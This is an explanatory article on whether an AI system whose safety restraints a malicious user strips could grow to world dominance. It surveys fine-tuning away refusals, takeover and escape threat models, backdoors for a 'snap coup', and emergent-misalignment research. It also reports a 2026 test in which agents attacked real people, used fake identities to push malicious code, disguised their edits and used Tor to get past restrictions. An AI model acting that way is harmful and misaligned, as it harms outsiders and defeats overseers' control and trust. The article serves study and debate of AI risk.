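# Whether an AI System Could Grow to Dominance After a Malicious User Removes Its Safety Restraints

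## What the question asks, and the steps from removal to dominance

Developers put limits, called safety restraints, on artificial intelligence (AI) systems. For example, a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent, and the company behind it watches for customers who use it to break into computers and closes their accounts. Many systems count as safe enough to use largely because of these restraints. Since at least 2015, researchers have asked what would happen if a malicious person got hold of such a system and removed them. The most far-reaching version of this question is whether the system could then grow until it, or the person directing it, dominated the world.

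Suppose a company publishes a capable language model that anyone may download. The model can write software, plan long projects and operate other programs, but it refuses to help with a break-in. Someone who wants to harm the world downloads it to rented computers, trains the refusals out of it and connects it to the internet. They then tell it to gather money, machines and influence, and to improve itself. The company cannot see any of this or turn the copy off. Nothing so far is exotic, since people download and retrain public models every day. The dispute is over whether the copy could go on to become dominant.

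### Weights and who holds them

In this scenario, a malicious user obtains a file containing an AI model's weights. These are the numbers that a computer adjusts during training until the model turns inputs into useful outputs, and they make up most of the model. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars, but copying the weights takes only a download and some disk space.

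Bengio and colleagues arrange the ways of sharing a model along a scale. At one end the developer keeps it entirely private. Further along, customers reach it through a chat application, or send it requests from their own software, or even pay to have it retrained on their own examples, while the weights stay with the developer. All of these are closed models. With an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1, anyone may download the weights. (People often call such models "open source", which is usually wrong, because the developers seldom publish the training code and data as well.)

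A developer can open a closed model at any time but can never close an open one, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, illustrate the difference with two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o, outside testers found that the new version flattered its users and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the old version. OpenAI could not do the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month. A website can take down its copy of a model, which will stop casual users, but it cannot remove the copies on other people's machines. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) distinguishes downloadable models by their wider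 access, more room for customisation, ability to run locally, and the developer's inability to withdraw access or monitor use. Honest and malicious users both benefit from the greater freedom to customise and run the model, but malicious users also benefit from the developer's inability to monitor what they do.

The usual way to alter a finished model is to fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. A hospital might fine-tune a model to write medical notes, or speakers of a minority language might teach it their language. Fine-tuning can also undo a model's safety training. Some companies sell fine-tuning of their closed models, and researchers have produced harmful behaviour this way too, but these companies still run the service and can inspect what customers submit.

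### Three kinds of restraint

Restraints differ in where they sit, and this decides what becomes of them when a stranger has the weights.

A behavioural restraint is training that makes a model decline requests it could fulfil. For example, a chatbot that will not discuss nerve agents may still know a good deal of chemistry. An external restraint sits outside the model, such as a filter that scans questions and answers, a ban on an abusive account, or a decision to run the model without internet access. A capability restraint limits what the model can do. In the standard example, a developer leaves texts on dangerous biology out of the training data so that the model never learns the subject.

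When someone runs a private copy of a model, only the external restraints disappear automatically, because they were never part of the weights and the user has no account to ban. A developer can publish a filter alongside an open-weight model, and honest businesses may welcome it, but Casper and colleagues call such tools trivial to disable for anyone who has the model.

Behavioural restraints are part of the model file, so a freshly downloaded copy still refuses what the original refused. Removing them takes some work, but little enough that Casper and colleagues expect defences only to make harmful fine-tuning onerous, since enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards.

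Capability restraints also survive the copying. They cannot be switched off, so a user who wants the missing ability must supply it. It is uncertain how well developers can build such restraints. Casper and colleagues cite several experiments in which filtering the training data sharply reduced what models knew about biological risks, and another in which filtering did nothing useful for gpt-oss. Developers are also limited in what they can sensibly leave out. Attack and defence in computer security require much of the same knowledge, and filtering out planning or programming in general would probably ruin the product. Yet a bid for power would need those abilities most. An unrestrained system has therefore usually lost its external and behavioural restraints but may still have some gaps in its knowledge.

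### What would count as dominance

Dominance means holding what is usually called a decisive strategic advantage. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined this in 2014 as, roughly, a lead in technology and other assets so large that its holder could dominate the whole world. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2017) uses his definition. The dominant system may still obey its malicious user or may have escaped that user's control.

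How strong an AI system must be to dominate depends on the opposition it faces. A few regiments with rifles could perhaps have conquered any kingdom of the year 1000, but they would lose to any modern state. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage*, a short reference entry, makes this point about technology in general. It adds that domination may be much harder than destruction, since a ruler of the world has to be safe from attack, perhaps from future attacks too. A malicious user's chances therefore depend mostly on how strong the downloaded system is relative to other people's AI systems, armies and police.

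Kaj Sotala, a researcher on AI risk, proposed the lower bar of a major strategic advantage, one large enough to pose a catastrophic risk to human society. Sotala counts a risk as catastrophic if it could do serious damage worldwide and kill ten million people or more. An attacker who released a disease that killed twenty million people, including the attacker, would have had a major strategic advantage without coming near a decisive one. Sotala thinks a few crucial capabilities could be enough for a major advantage.

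### Early statements of the worry

Yampolskiy (2015), in *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI*, sorted dangerous systems by whether they became dangerous before or after deployment, and by whether the cause was somebody's purpose, a mistake, the environment, or the system's own development. Of the eight resulting categories, "On Purpose – Post Deployment" covers the malicious user. Yampolskiy argues that even if developers succeed in making a safe AI, somebody may later make it unsafe by feeding it lies, ordering it to do harm, or breaking in and altering it. In one of the paper's examples, a system works to cure cancer until an intruder reverses a single sign in its goal, after which it works to cause as many cases as it can. The example is less suited to a language model, which has no single written-out goal with a sign to reverse. The paper also expected off-the-shelf AI to which a buyer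 would "just add goals", which is a fair description of a downloaded model that acts on instructions.

Yampolskiy thought deliberate malice was the hardest danger to defend against, because a person who wants a harmful system can build in every flaw that others introduce by accident. He concluded that little could be done about it once AI was widespread. The paper also gives a reason to treat malicious users separately. When somebody has made a system dangerous on purpose, sceptics about AI risk can't dismiss the danger, as they often do, by replying that the feared behaviour is a side effect of particular designs and may never appear. The danger from a malicious user therefore doesn't depend on whether an AI would turn on people of its own accord, which has long been disputed and remains unresolved.

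Turchin and Denkenberger, in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, set up a larger grid. One axis is the power of the AI, from narrow systems with a single skill, through "young" AI slightly above human level, to a mature AI that rules the planet. The other is the agency that causes the disaster, such as human error, human terror, or the AI's own aims. One column, headed "AI aligned with malevolent humans", lists a doomsday weapon for blackmailing the world at the level of young AI and "Evil AI" at the level of mature AI. Alignment research tries to make a system do what its operators want, and the AI in this column is aligned in that sense with operators who want people dead.

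Turchin and Denkenberger also allow that an AI could win a decisive advantage without improving itself much, and they call such an AI the ultimate weapon for its owner. In one of their examples, the AI helps to develop new military technology. In another, it serves the secret service of a nuclear superpower, which already has an army, a spying apparatus and almost unlimited money. These examples are less alarming for the case of a lone user than the phrase "ultimate weapon" suggests, because the AI multiplies what its owner has, and a person with rented computers has very little.

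Neither classification estimates how likely its entries are, and people who now write safety guidance for open-weight models have given this one less weight. Tse and colleagues list untraceable misuse and stripped safeguards among the risks of open release. They leave out loss of control, where no one can rein in AI systems, because they find no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse than closed release does. They say they will add the risk if such evidence turns up. One of the two organisations behind their framework, the Chinese company Z.AI, publishes open-weight models and so has a stake in the finding.

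### Five steps

For removal to end in dominance, five things have to happen.

1. The user obtains the system. An open-weight model takes a download and enough hardware to run it. For the largest models that hardware is substantial, and so is the skill, which leads Tse and colleagues to expect the danger mainly from well-resourced actors. The weights of a closed model would have to leak, or the user would have to steal them.
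2. The user removes the restraints.
3. The system turns out to have enough latent capability, meaning what a model could do if it did not refuse and somebody used it as skilfully as possible. Removing refusals uncovers ability that is already there.
4. The system grows. It acquires more hardware, faster hardware or better software, and the gains help it to make further gains.
5. The system outruns everyone else, including the owners of the frontier systems, the most capable in existence at the time.

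Turchin and Denkenberger guess that about 100 teams are working towards general AI and that all of them will succeed within two years of each other. If evenly spaced, the teams would succeed about seven days apart, and Turchin and Denkenberger doubt that a week is long enough for the leading team to make its lead decisive. Whatever the exact numbers, a crowded field makes for short leads, and a malicious user who starts from somebody else's published model may well start behind.

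Engineers have long split a feared event into the conditions that must all hold for it to happen. Analysts of nuclear power stations draw the result as a fault tree, with the feared event at the top, the conditions that could produce it in the row below, and the causes of each condition below that. Logic gates join the rows. An AND gate means that every condition must hold, and an OR gate means that any one is enough.

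Barrett and Baum drew such a tree for a catastrophe caused by a superintelligence, an AI much more intelligent than people in all respects. In their scenario, people build a "seed" AI that improves itself repeatedly until one or more superintelligences gain a decisive strategic advantage, which they use to cause the catastrophe. This requires six conditions. Three concern how the AI gains power: self-improvement can lead that far, somebody builds the seed AI, and efforts to contain it fail. The other three concern how it uses that power: its makers fail to give it safe goals, it does not develop safe goals by itself, and nobody deters it.

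The malicious user falls under "adversary failure" in this tree, where a rogue employee, a rival team or another AI interferes and makes the AI's goals unsafe. This is only one of five causes under an OR gate, any of which is enough for the makers to fail to give the AI safe goals. But a person who holds the weights also removes any confinement built into the system, which belongs to the separate containment branch. Because one act both makes the goals unsafe and weakens containment, an analyst who estimated the two probabilities separately and multiplied them would get too low a figure. The remaining barriers are the ones the user does not control. They include natural limits on how fast a system can improve, and what Barrett and Baum call AI enforcement, in which other AI systems hold the dangerous one back. These correspond closely to the steps of growing and outrunning everyone else.

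Barrett and Baum put no probabilities on their tree because they thought rigorous figures would take much more research. They did include catch-all branches for causes nobody had thought of. A chain of five steps has no such branches, so it can miss a route to dominance.

### One user and a thousand

It is still useful to see how such a chain behaves with numbers in it. The following numbers are invented and estimate nothing. Let a given malicious user have a 0.5 chance of obtaining a suitable system and, after that, a 0.9 chance of removing its restraints. Let the chance be 0.5 that the system has enough latent capability, 0.1 that it then grows, and 0.05 that it then outruns everyone. Each figure assumes that the earlier steps have already happened, which is what makes it legitimate to multiply them:

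0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.001125, or about 0.11%.

That is roughly one chance in 900. If 1,000 such users try and their outcomes are independent, the chance that all of them fail is 0.998875^1000, or about 0.32. The chance that at least one succeeds is then about 68%.

Independence is a strong assumption, though. All 1,000 users may be downloading the same few models, with the same latent capability. Whether a system can improve itself quickly on modest hardware may also depend on the technology rather than the user, and the world's defences are the same for everyone. If so, these steps succeed or fail for all users together. At least one user is practically certain to obtain a system and remove its restraints, so the overall chance of dominance is about 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.25%.

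| Steps that turn on facts shared by all users | Chance that at least one of 1,000 users succeeds |
|---|---|
| None | about 68% |
| Outrunning everyone else | about 5% |
| Growth and outrunning everyone else | about 0.5% |
| Latent capability, growth and outrunning everyone else | about 0.25% |

Two people who agree on all five invented numbers could still differ by a factor of about 270 in their estimates of the danger if they disagree about which steps are shared. They would also disagree about whether the number of users matters. Going from 1,000 users to 10,000 makes success nearly certain if each user's outcome is independent, but it changes nothing if latent capability, growth and outrunning are all shared.

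Sharing can also help malicious users. Even if only one user in a thousand could remove a model's restraints, there would be a 63% chance that at least one of 1,000 who tried would succeed. That person could then post the altered model for all the others, so one success could be enough. Tse and colleagues warn of this kind of spread, and Casper and colleagues report that thousands of open-weight text models with deliberately disabled safeguards already exist.

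The other steps are harder to classify. Latent capability depends partly on the model and partly on the user's skill. Growth depends on the technology, but also on how much money and hardware a particular user can get. Outrunning everyone else cannot be wholly independent across users, because only one party can dominate the world. Even where the facts are the same for all users of today's models, they may change with the next generation of models, so each generation is a separate chance. On the invented numbers, ten generations with a 0.25% chance each would add up to about 2.5%.

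## The view that an unrestrained system could take over

Some writers on AI think that a system without restraints could grow so fast that nobody would have time to respond. On this view, the two steps that look hardest for a malicious user, growing the system and getting ahead of everyone else, are nearly one step, because growth that fast would leave everyone else behind, whatever resources they started with.

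### An essay and an email

The blogger Scott Alexander made an early version of the argument in *Should AI Be Open?*, a Slate Star Codex post responding to the founding of OpenAI in December 2015. OpenAI's founders had promised to make their AI available to everyone, and the journalist Steven Levy asked whether this would empower a "Dr. Evil". Alexander disagreed with the answer from co-founder Sam Altman, who said that many AIs would work to stop the occasional bad actor.

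Alexander imagines a race between two researchers. Dr. Good tests an AI until confident that it is safe, while Dr. Amoral only wants to finish first. Skipping the tests saves time, so Dr. Amoral would win if the two were otherwise evenly matched. Alexander had hoped that the best researchers would join Dr. Good and provide an advantage, but publishing the work removes it. If Dr. Good discovers the principles and puts the plans on the internet without switching anything on, Dr. Amoral can download them and switch the machine on. The most careless person in the world would then determine how soon an AI is switched on.

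All of this assumes a hard takeoff, in which an AI goes from the intelligence of a cow to far beyond any human in about a month. Alexander bases his case for this on evolution. Getting from cows to spear-carrying hominids took about twenty million years, but getting from those hominids to people with nuclear weapons took only tens of thousands, so he argues that a small further improvement in brains can make an enormous practical difference. He adds that birth canals limit the size of human heads but not of computers, so the rest of the way to superhuman AI might mostly require simulating more neurons. The comparison is weaker than it seems, because people 50,000 years ago had much the same brains as people today, and most of the progress from spears to nuclear weapons came from generations of people building on each other's knowledge.

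Alexander worried much less about malice than about carelessness. Alexander would be relieved to learn that a Dr. Evil controlled the first superintelligence, having expected that no human would. A government would probably act once somebody became, say, a quarter as powerful as itself, so a malicious user could overpower it only with an AI that became more powerful than the army before anyone noticed. Alexander conceded that if an AI could do that and remain obedient, "we actually do have to worry about Dr. Evil", but doubted that anyone would get an AI that both grew that fast and obeyed its user.

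On 2 January 2016 Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI laboratory DeepMind, sent the essay to Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, and warned that publishing everything might increase the risk to the world. Ilya Sutskever, also a co-founder, summarized the essay in a reply to Musk. He wrote that if a hard takeoff happens, and a safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one, then publishing everything makes it easy for someone unscrupulous with an "overwhelming amount of hardware" to build an unsafe AI that takes off. Sutskever recommended becoming less open as advanced AI came closer, but thought sharing everything was right for the time being because it helped with recruitment. Musk answered "Yup". Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) reproduces the exchange from the records of Musk's lawsuit against Altman. OpenAI (2024) had published part of it to show that Musk never understood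 the company's mission as a promise to give away its most advanced systems.

Sutskever's summary is closer to the case of a malicious user than the essay is, because it describes an unscrupulous researcher instead of a careless one. But that researcher has an overwhelming amount of hardware, which most malicious people don't have. Both texts are also mainly about published research, which somebody would still have to use to build an AI, whereas a downloaded model is already built.

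### Four premises

With some help from Bostrom and others, the essay and the email support an argument with four premises:

1. Safety is something that developers add to an AI system, so somebody else can take it away.
2. One hostile holder of the system is enough.
3. A capable system can improve itself and gather resources.
4. An early lead compounds until nobody can catch up.

Removing safety restraints might give a system a competitive advantage as well as make it willing to cause harm. Bostrom (2016), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, considers cases in which safety slows an AI down or delays it. A safe AI might run a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, or its developer might need six more months to build the controls after the rest of the system works. In a close race, a developer who accepts either disadvantage loses the lead to one who doesn't. Current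 restraints probably don't slow systems by anything like a hundredfold. Teaching a language model to refuse hardly slows it down, so a user who trains the refusals away gets a more willing system but very little extra speed. The delay is more realistic, since a developer who spends months on testing gives that time to competitors who skip it.

*How Rogue AIs may Arise*, by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, makes the fullest case that one hostile person is enough. He argues that anger, hatred, conspiracy theories and psychotic episodes already drive some people to violence, but the harm stays limited because such people are fairly rare and generally lack the means to do anything catastrophic. A publicly available recipe for a dangerous AI would give them the means. A nuclear bomb takes huge capital and expertise and destroys one city or region, whereas the owner of a capable AI could give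 it a murderous goal in ordinary language. Bengio added that the AI of the time was not powerful enough for this. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) also lists releasing AIs to pursue harmful goals on their own among the malicious uses it worries about.

Malicious users also make it easier to explain how an AI could get out of its makers' control, which was a difficulty in older stories of AI takeover. Sotala, in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, points out that people may let it out themselves. A company might put an AI in charge of its business because its competitors have done so. Sotala notes that firms already trust trading programs with enormous sums, even though a fault in one cost Knight Capital $440 million in 2012. Others might free an AI because they think confinement is wrong or are confident that the AI is harmless. Somebody close to death or losing a war might reasonably prefer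 a small chance that a dangerous AI would save them to no chance at all.

Two years later Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, added criminal and terrorist reasons to the list. An AI set loose by its owner can start with the owner's resources, whereas an escaped AI must find money and machines while hiding from its makers, and one still in their custody must find them while being watched. A government has far more resources than a lone terrorist, and one that is losing a war could become desperate enough to remove its own system's restraints.

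### Growth and resources

Sotala describes three ways an AI could gain power suddenly. In a hardware overhang, computers become powerful long before anyone knows how to use them well, so the first program that can do so has plenty of cheap hardware to run on. In a speed explosion, AIs design faster computers, run on them, and design the next ones sooner. In an intelligence explosion, an AI designs a smarter AI, which designs an even smarter one. Each could trigger or strengthen the others.

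A speed explosion could be abrupt because each redesign would take less time than the last. If the first redesign takes two years and each generation works twice as fast as the one before, the next three take one year, six months and three months. The whole series would take less than four years, however many redesigns there were before physical limits stopped the process. But Sotala accepts that the pace depends on automating most of the manufacturing. A malicious user doesn't own a chip factory, and would have to rely on better software and whatever hardware the system could rent or steal.

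People also dispute whether an AI would try to gather resources at all. The usual argument is that money, computing power and survival help with almost any goal, so an AI with almost any goal will want them. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, in *Artificial Intelligence*, review objections to this, including that future AIs' actual goals may not be typical of goals in general. They also mention, in a footnote, that humans might deliberately give an AI power-seeking goals, which would make the usual argument unnecessary. A malicious user does this. Bales and colleagues also report Peter Salib's argument that an AI might avoid improving itself because it could not be sure that its successor would share its goals, but an obedient AI would improve itself anyway if its owner told it to.

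The system would not need to own everything it uses. In a 2014 online discussion of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, led by Katja Grace, one reader cited the Spanish conquest of the Aztec and Inca empires as an example of a few hundred men with better technology defeating millions. Others objected that disease, hostages and large numbers of local allies had helped the Spanish. The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo replied that an AI could have allies too, perhaps by advising one side in a war between humans and ending up in charge. The example makes it more plausible that a small party could win, but the Spanish allies mostly had their own reasons to fight, and a malicious user would need to find people in a similar position.

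### How a small lead could become decisive

Bostrom's argument for a decisive strategic advantage depends on the gap between the leading project and the next one. In *Superintelligence 7*, Katja Grace (2014) summarises his argument that leading technological projects have historically been a few months to a few years ahead of their followers. If AI takes decades to go from human level to superintelligence, a lead of a few months gives little advantage. If it takes weeks, the leader may finish before the next project has begun that transition. Even a follower that has begun may be far behind when the leader reaches superintelligence, because growth speeds up over time.

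That last point depends on the kind of growth. If a system's capability doubles every week, a project that is seven days ahead is always twice as capable as its follower. If capability doubles once a year, the same lead makes the project only about 1.3% more capable. But if each doubling takes half as long as the last, as in the speed explosion, the leader's relative advantage grows. When the leader is *d* days from its limit and the follower is seven days behind, the leader's capability is (*d* + 7)/*d* times the follower's. The leader is 7% ahead with 100 days to go, twice as capable with seven days to go, and eight times as capable with one day to go, at least for a day or so.

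By the same formula, a malicious user who starts behind with somebody else's model falls further behind with every doubling. The user can get ahead only if the leading developers hold back, as in the case of Dr. Good and Dr. Amoral. If careful developers have a system that could improve itself and decline to let it, the first person reckless enough to try would take the lead. The takeover view therefore requires both fast growth and caution from other developers. A developer that already uses its best models to build better ones is not holding back in this way.

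Openness could also help a small group by supplying most of the ideas it needs. In a footnote, Bostrom gives a toy model in which building an AI takes *k* separate ideas. If a lone researcher has a chance *p* of finding each idea in the time available, and a large group has a chance *q*, then the group is (*q*/*p*)^*k* times as likely to find them all. If *p* is 0.1 and the group has ten equally able members, *q* is about 0.65. When five ideas are missing, the group is nearly 12,000 times as likely to succeed. When everyone has published and only one idea is missing, it is 6.5 times as likely, which is less than its tenfold advantage in numbers. Bostrom limits this conclusion to a world where only a final piece of software is missing. If hardware is the bottleneck, openness favours people who are already rich and powerful.

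In a reply to Grace's discussion, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano estimated that a team with a billion dollars would have to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world. He thought this conceivable but unlikely. By the same estimate, a person with a million dollars' worth of computing would need a ten-million-fold improvement. One reader objected that a project needn't outproduce the whole world if it can steal, or if it only has to defeat the world's militaries. Christiano answered that even a thousandfold gain would leave a billion-dollar team smaller than those militaries. Kokotajlo (2019) later argued that a project could win a decisive advantage without any sudden jump, so not everyone who takes the danger seriously assumes a hard takeoff.

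The argument depends most on the premise that an early lead compounds. Alexander says that if AI moves slowly from below human level to above it, the likely result is many AIs of about equal power, and OpenAI's plan to share them makes sense. Sutskever's summary also begins with a condition about the speed of progress. If progress is slow, a hostile user would be one of a great many people who have AI, and a good number of the others would be better equipped. Every system could lose its safety restraints and be able to improve itself without anyone coming to dominate.

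### Whether the user would keep control

After a takeover, the user could rule the world through an obedient system, or the system could escape everyone's control, including the user's. In *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues find the same split among experts in general. Believers in what they call the dominance doctrine expect the first actor with superintelligence to be able to disarm all its opponents easily. Believers in the extinction doctrine largely agree about how fast AI will advance and how powerful it will become, but expect nobody to control it.

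Discussions of dominance mostly concern states, usually the United States and China. But Amadori and colleagues also describe a "snap coup", in which whoever controls a state's superintelligence overthrows that state's government. An engineer or an intruder could prepare for this by planting a backdoor that lets them take command of the system. This is a better route for a malicious user than downloading a public model, because they start with the leading system and the hardware it runs on, but it requires access that hardly anyone has.

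Bengio gives reasons to expect an AI to escape its user's control. An AI pursuing a goal must set itself smaller goals, which its owner may never have thought of. If an army orders an AI to destroy the enemy's computer networks, for example, the AI may conclude that it first needs more data and experience, and treat people as obstacles to getting them. Similarly, an AI told to seize power may come to treat its user as an obstacle. Bengio expects goals to be easy to give in ordinary language, but allows that the AI may understand them imperfectly. Malicious users would have this problem as much as well-meaning ones.

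Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares defend the strongest form of this position in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that because developers train an AI until it performs well rather than programming its motives directly, a capable system ends up with strange drives that nobody chose. In their view, a superintelligence would pursue those drives and destroy humanity because people were in the way or made of useful material. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, the intentions of the person in charge make no difference to the outcome, because a malicious person could not control a superintelligence any better than a well-meaning one. Experts disagree widely about the risk. Amadori and colleagues cite estimates of the chance that uncontrolled superintelligence will wipe out humanity, ranging from 0%, by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to more than 95%, by Yudkowsky.

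A malicious user's goal determines how much they need to control the system. A user who wants to rule fails if the system escapes, but one who wants everyone dead, like Bengio's genocidal user, may not care. Safety techniques that make an AI do what its operator intends would also help a would-be ruler, so if researchers learn to control superintelligence, a takeover by an obedient system becomes more likely relative to an escape. However, a user who retrains a model might damage whatever made it obedient.

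### What harmful retraining does to a model

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security hole without mentioning it. They then asked the model about unrelated subjects, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight questions they had selected, it gave malicious or otherwise misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. The rate was lower on a broader set of questions. The fine-tuned model wrote, for instance, that AIs should enslave people, and it gave advice that could have injured the person asking.

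Later work found the effect in other settings. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and encouragement to take up dangerous sports. The models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, and the effect appeared even in a model with only half a billion weights, which is tiny by current standards. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers largely reversed the change by training on a few hundred good examples.

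This result supports the escape version less than it first appears to. It suggests that a user who trains a model to do one kind of harm may end up with a model that is hostile in general, including to its user, but two comparisons by Betley and colleagues count against this. In the first, they kept the faulty code but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code to use in a security class, and the broad misalignment almost disappeared. In the second, they tested a model trained to comply with harmful requests. It complied much more readily than the model trained on faulty code, but gave far fewer misaligned answers to the unrelated questions. The broad misalignment seems to come from teaching a model to harm the person it is helping. A malicious user would want a model that helps its owner to harm others, and training for that looks more like the training in the two comparisons.

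These experiments are mild evidence that a user can remove refusals without turning the model against them. They don't show what happens when someone trains a much more capable system to be loyal to one person and to seek power for years. The models mostly answered questions and wrote code, and none had an opportunity to escape. A user could also test for hostility and train it away, as researchers at OpenAI did, though a capable system might learn to hide it.

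### A test that reached real people

In July 2026 AI agents did attack real people, although nobody had asked them to. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had given the agents an exercise that required them to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. It gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure everything the models could do. In 10 runs an agent acted against real people or organisations on the live internet, and AISI counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs (about 21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

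In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project. It looked up the project's maintainers, created several fake identities, and used them to pressure a maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the submission, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. One agent also left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same exercise, and later agents found and reused its accounts.

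The agents did all this to complete the exercise. In some runs, a faulty prompt led them to believe they could solve it only by going beyond its intended scope, but AISI reports that they behaved this way even in some runs where they had everything they needed. Nobody had told them to leave outsiders alone. They did not try to break out of the test environment or attack AISI's own systems. This looks more like pursuing an assigned goal by any available means than trying to gain independence.

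It is less clear how Mythos 5 understood the situation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, October 2026) describes simulations that replayed the events. The model often used bad arguments to conclude that its targets were part of the exercise. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. AISI (2026) adds in its own October account that telling the model its target was a real and unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks. The researchers found similar but weaker results in other companies' models. A belief that nothing is real is therefore a poor excuse for what happened, and a model that produces such excuses is harder to monitor.

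Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) calls the conduct a severe form of dishonesty. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but their output also stated more often that they were in a test. Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). A malicious user who tested a retrained system before relying on it would face the same uncertainty.

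A malicious user might not regard the July behaviour as disobedience, because it served the assigned goal and broke only limits that such a user would never have set. But anyone trying to take over has other limits, such as staying hidden and not provoking people too early. Mythos 5 used the anonymity network Tor to get around restrictions, which set off the alarm that ended the tests. AISI had removed some of the model's external restraints but had not changed its training. Retraining might make the model more reckless or teach it to respect the new owner's limits, but nobody tried either in July.

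## The view that better-equipped rivals would hold it in check

Others would have powerful AI systems besides the malicious user. The companies that build the best models would have newer ones, governments and large firms could pay to use those, and anybody could download the public model that the user started from. On this view, an unrestrained system would face opponents at least as capable as itself, and they would stop it long before it dominated the world.

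### Many AIs against one

Elon Musk and Sam Altman gave an early version of this answer in December 2015, when Steven Levy interviewed them about founding OpenAI. In an excerpt on Slate Star Codex, Musk said that having many AIs was probably better than having only a few. Bostrom quotes him calling giving AI to as many people as possible "the best defense against the misuse of AI". Musk reasoned that if everyone had AI, no person or small group could use it to overpower the rest.

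When Levy asked about Dr. Evil, Altman compared AI to ordinary life, where most people are good and together contain the dangerous few. He was more worried about a single AI "a billion times more powerful than anything else", because nothing could counteract it if it went wrong or Dr. Evil got hold of it.

Altman's comparison works best if the AIs are roughly equal, because then the larger group has the advantage. But people contain criminals largely through police, courts and locks, which somebody had to build and pay for, and handing out AI does not create an equivalent. Altman also did not explain why the AIs would stay roughly equal. Later work suggests that they would be very unequal, with the malicious user among the worse equipped.

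### Why an old model would meet newer ones

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) starts from the falling cost of training. Training a program to classify a standard set of images with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, because chips delivered more computation per dollar and better methods needed less computation. The paper expresses the relationship between spending and performance as *p* = *f*(*i*), where *i* is the money spent on computing power for training, *p* is the performance of the resulting model, and *f* is how efficiently money turns into performance.

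When *f* improves, a given level of performance costs less, so more people can afford it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. They also describe a performance effect, in which a given budget buys more performance, so the biggest spenders move on to something better. People who worry that dangerous abilities will spread tend to think only of the access effect.

Some invented numbers show how the two combine. Suppose that the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls tenfold every two years, slightly slower than in the image example, and that a dangerous capability would cost $10 billion to train today. A developer that spends $1 billion on training can afford it in two years, a firm that spends $10 million in six, and a person with $10,000 in twelve. By then the developer has had ten years to prepare, and its $1 billion buys training that would cost $1,000 trillion at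 today's prices. If their budgets never change, the person stays ten years behind the developer, because falling costs help both equally.

The biggest spenders have also raised their budgets. Pilz and colleagues cite estimates of $4.6 million for training OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 and up to $100 million for GPT-4 in 2023. Leading developers increasingly keep their best methods secret, so efficiency improvements don't reach everyone at the same time.

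However, a malicious user who downloads a model avoids most of the ten-year gap. That gap applies if people can use only models they trained themselves, an assumption Pilz and colleagues drop later in the paper because developers publish weights and sophisticated thieves may steal them. If the developer in the example published each model a year after training it, the person with $10,000 would be one year behind instead of ten. The size of the gap would then depend on what developers release and how well they guard the rest.

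A user who downloads a model still needs hardware to run it. A developer with 100,000 times the user's money can run roughly 100,000 times as many copies of a similar model. This advantage matters most once improving a model no longer makes it more useful, as happened with programs that read handwritten digits, which passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s. Latecomers then catch up in quality, but Pilz and colleagues expect the biggest spenders to keep an advantage in how many copies they can run and how fast.

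A defender could use these advantages to find security holes in widely used software and get them fixed before a weaker model finds them. The developers with the newest models would also usually find a dangerous capability first, which would give everyone some warning. But they may miss it in testing and learn of it only after releasing the model, when a malicious user could already have the same capability.

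### Capability without power

A malicious user's system would also start with very little power. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor define power as the ability to modify one's environment. They argue that humanity owes its power more to knowledge and tools than to better brains. They think society can let AI systems' capability, meaning what the systems are able to do, grow without letting them gain dangerous amounts of power. In their account, people who worry about superintelligence usually take the growth of power more or less for granted and concentrate on giving the AI good aims.

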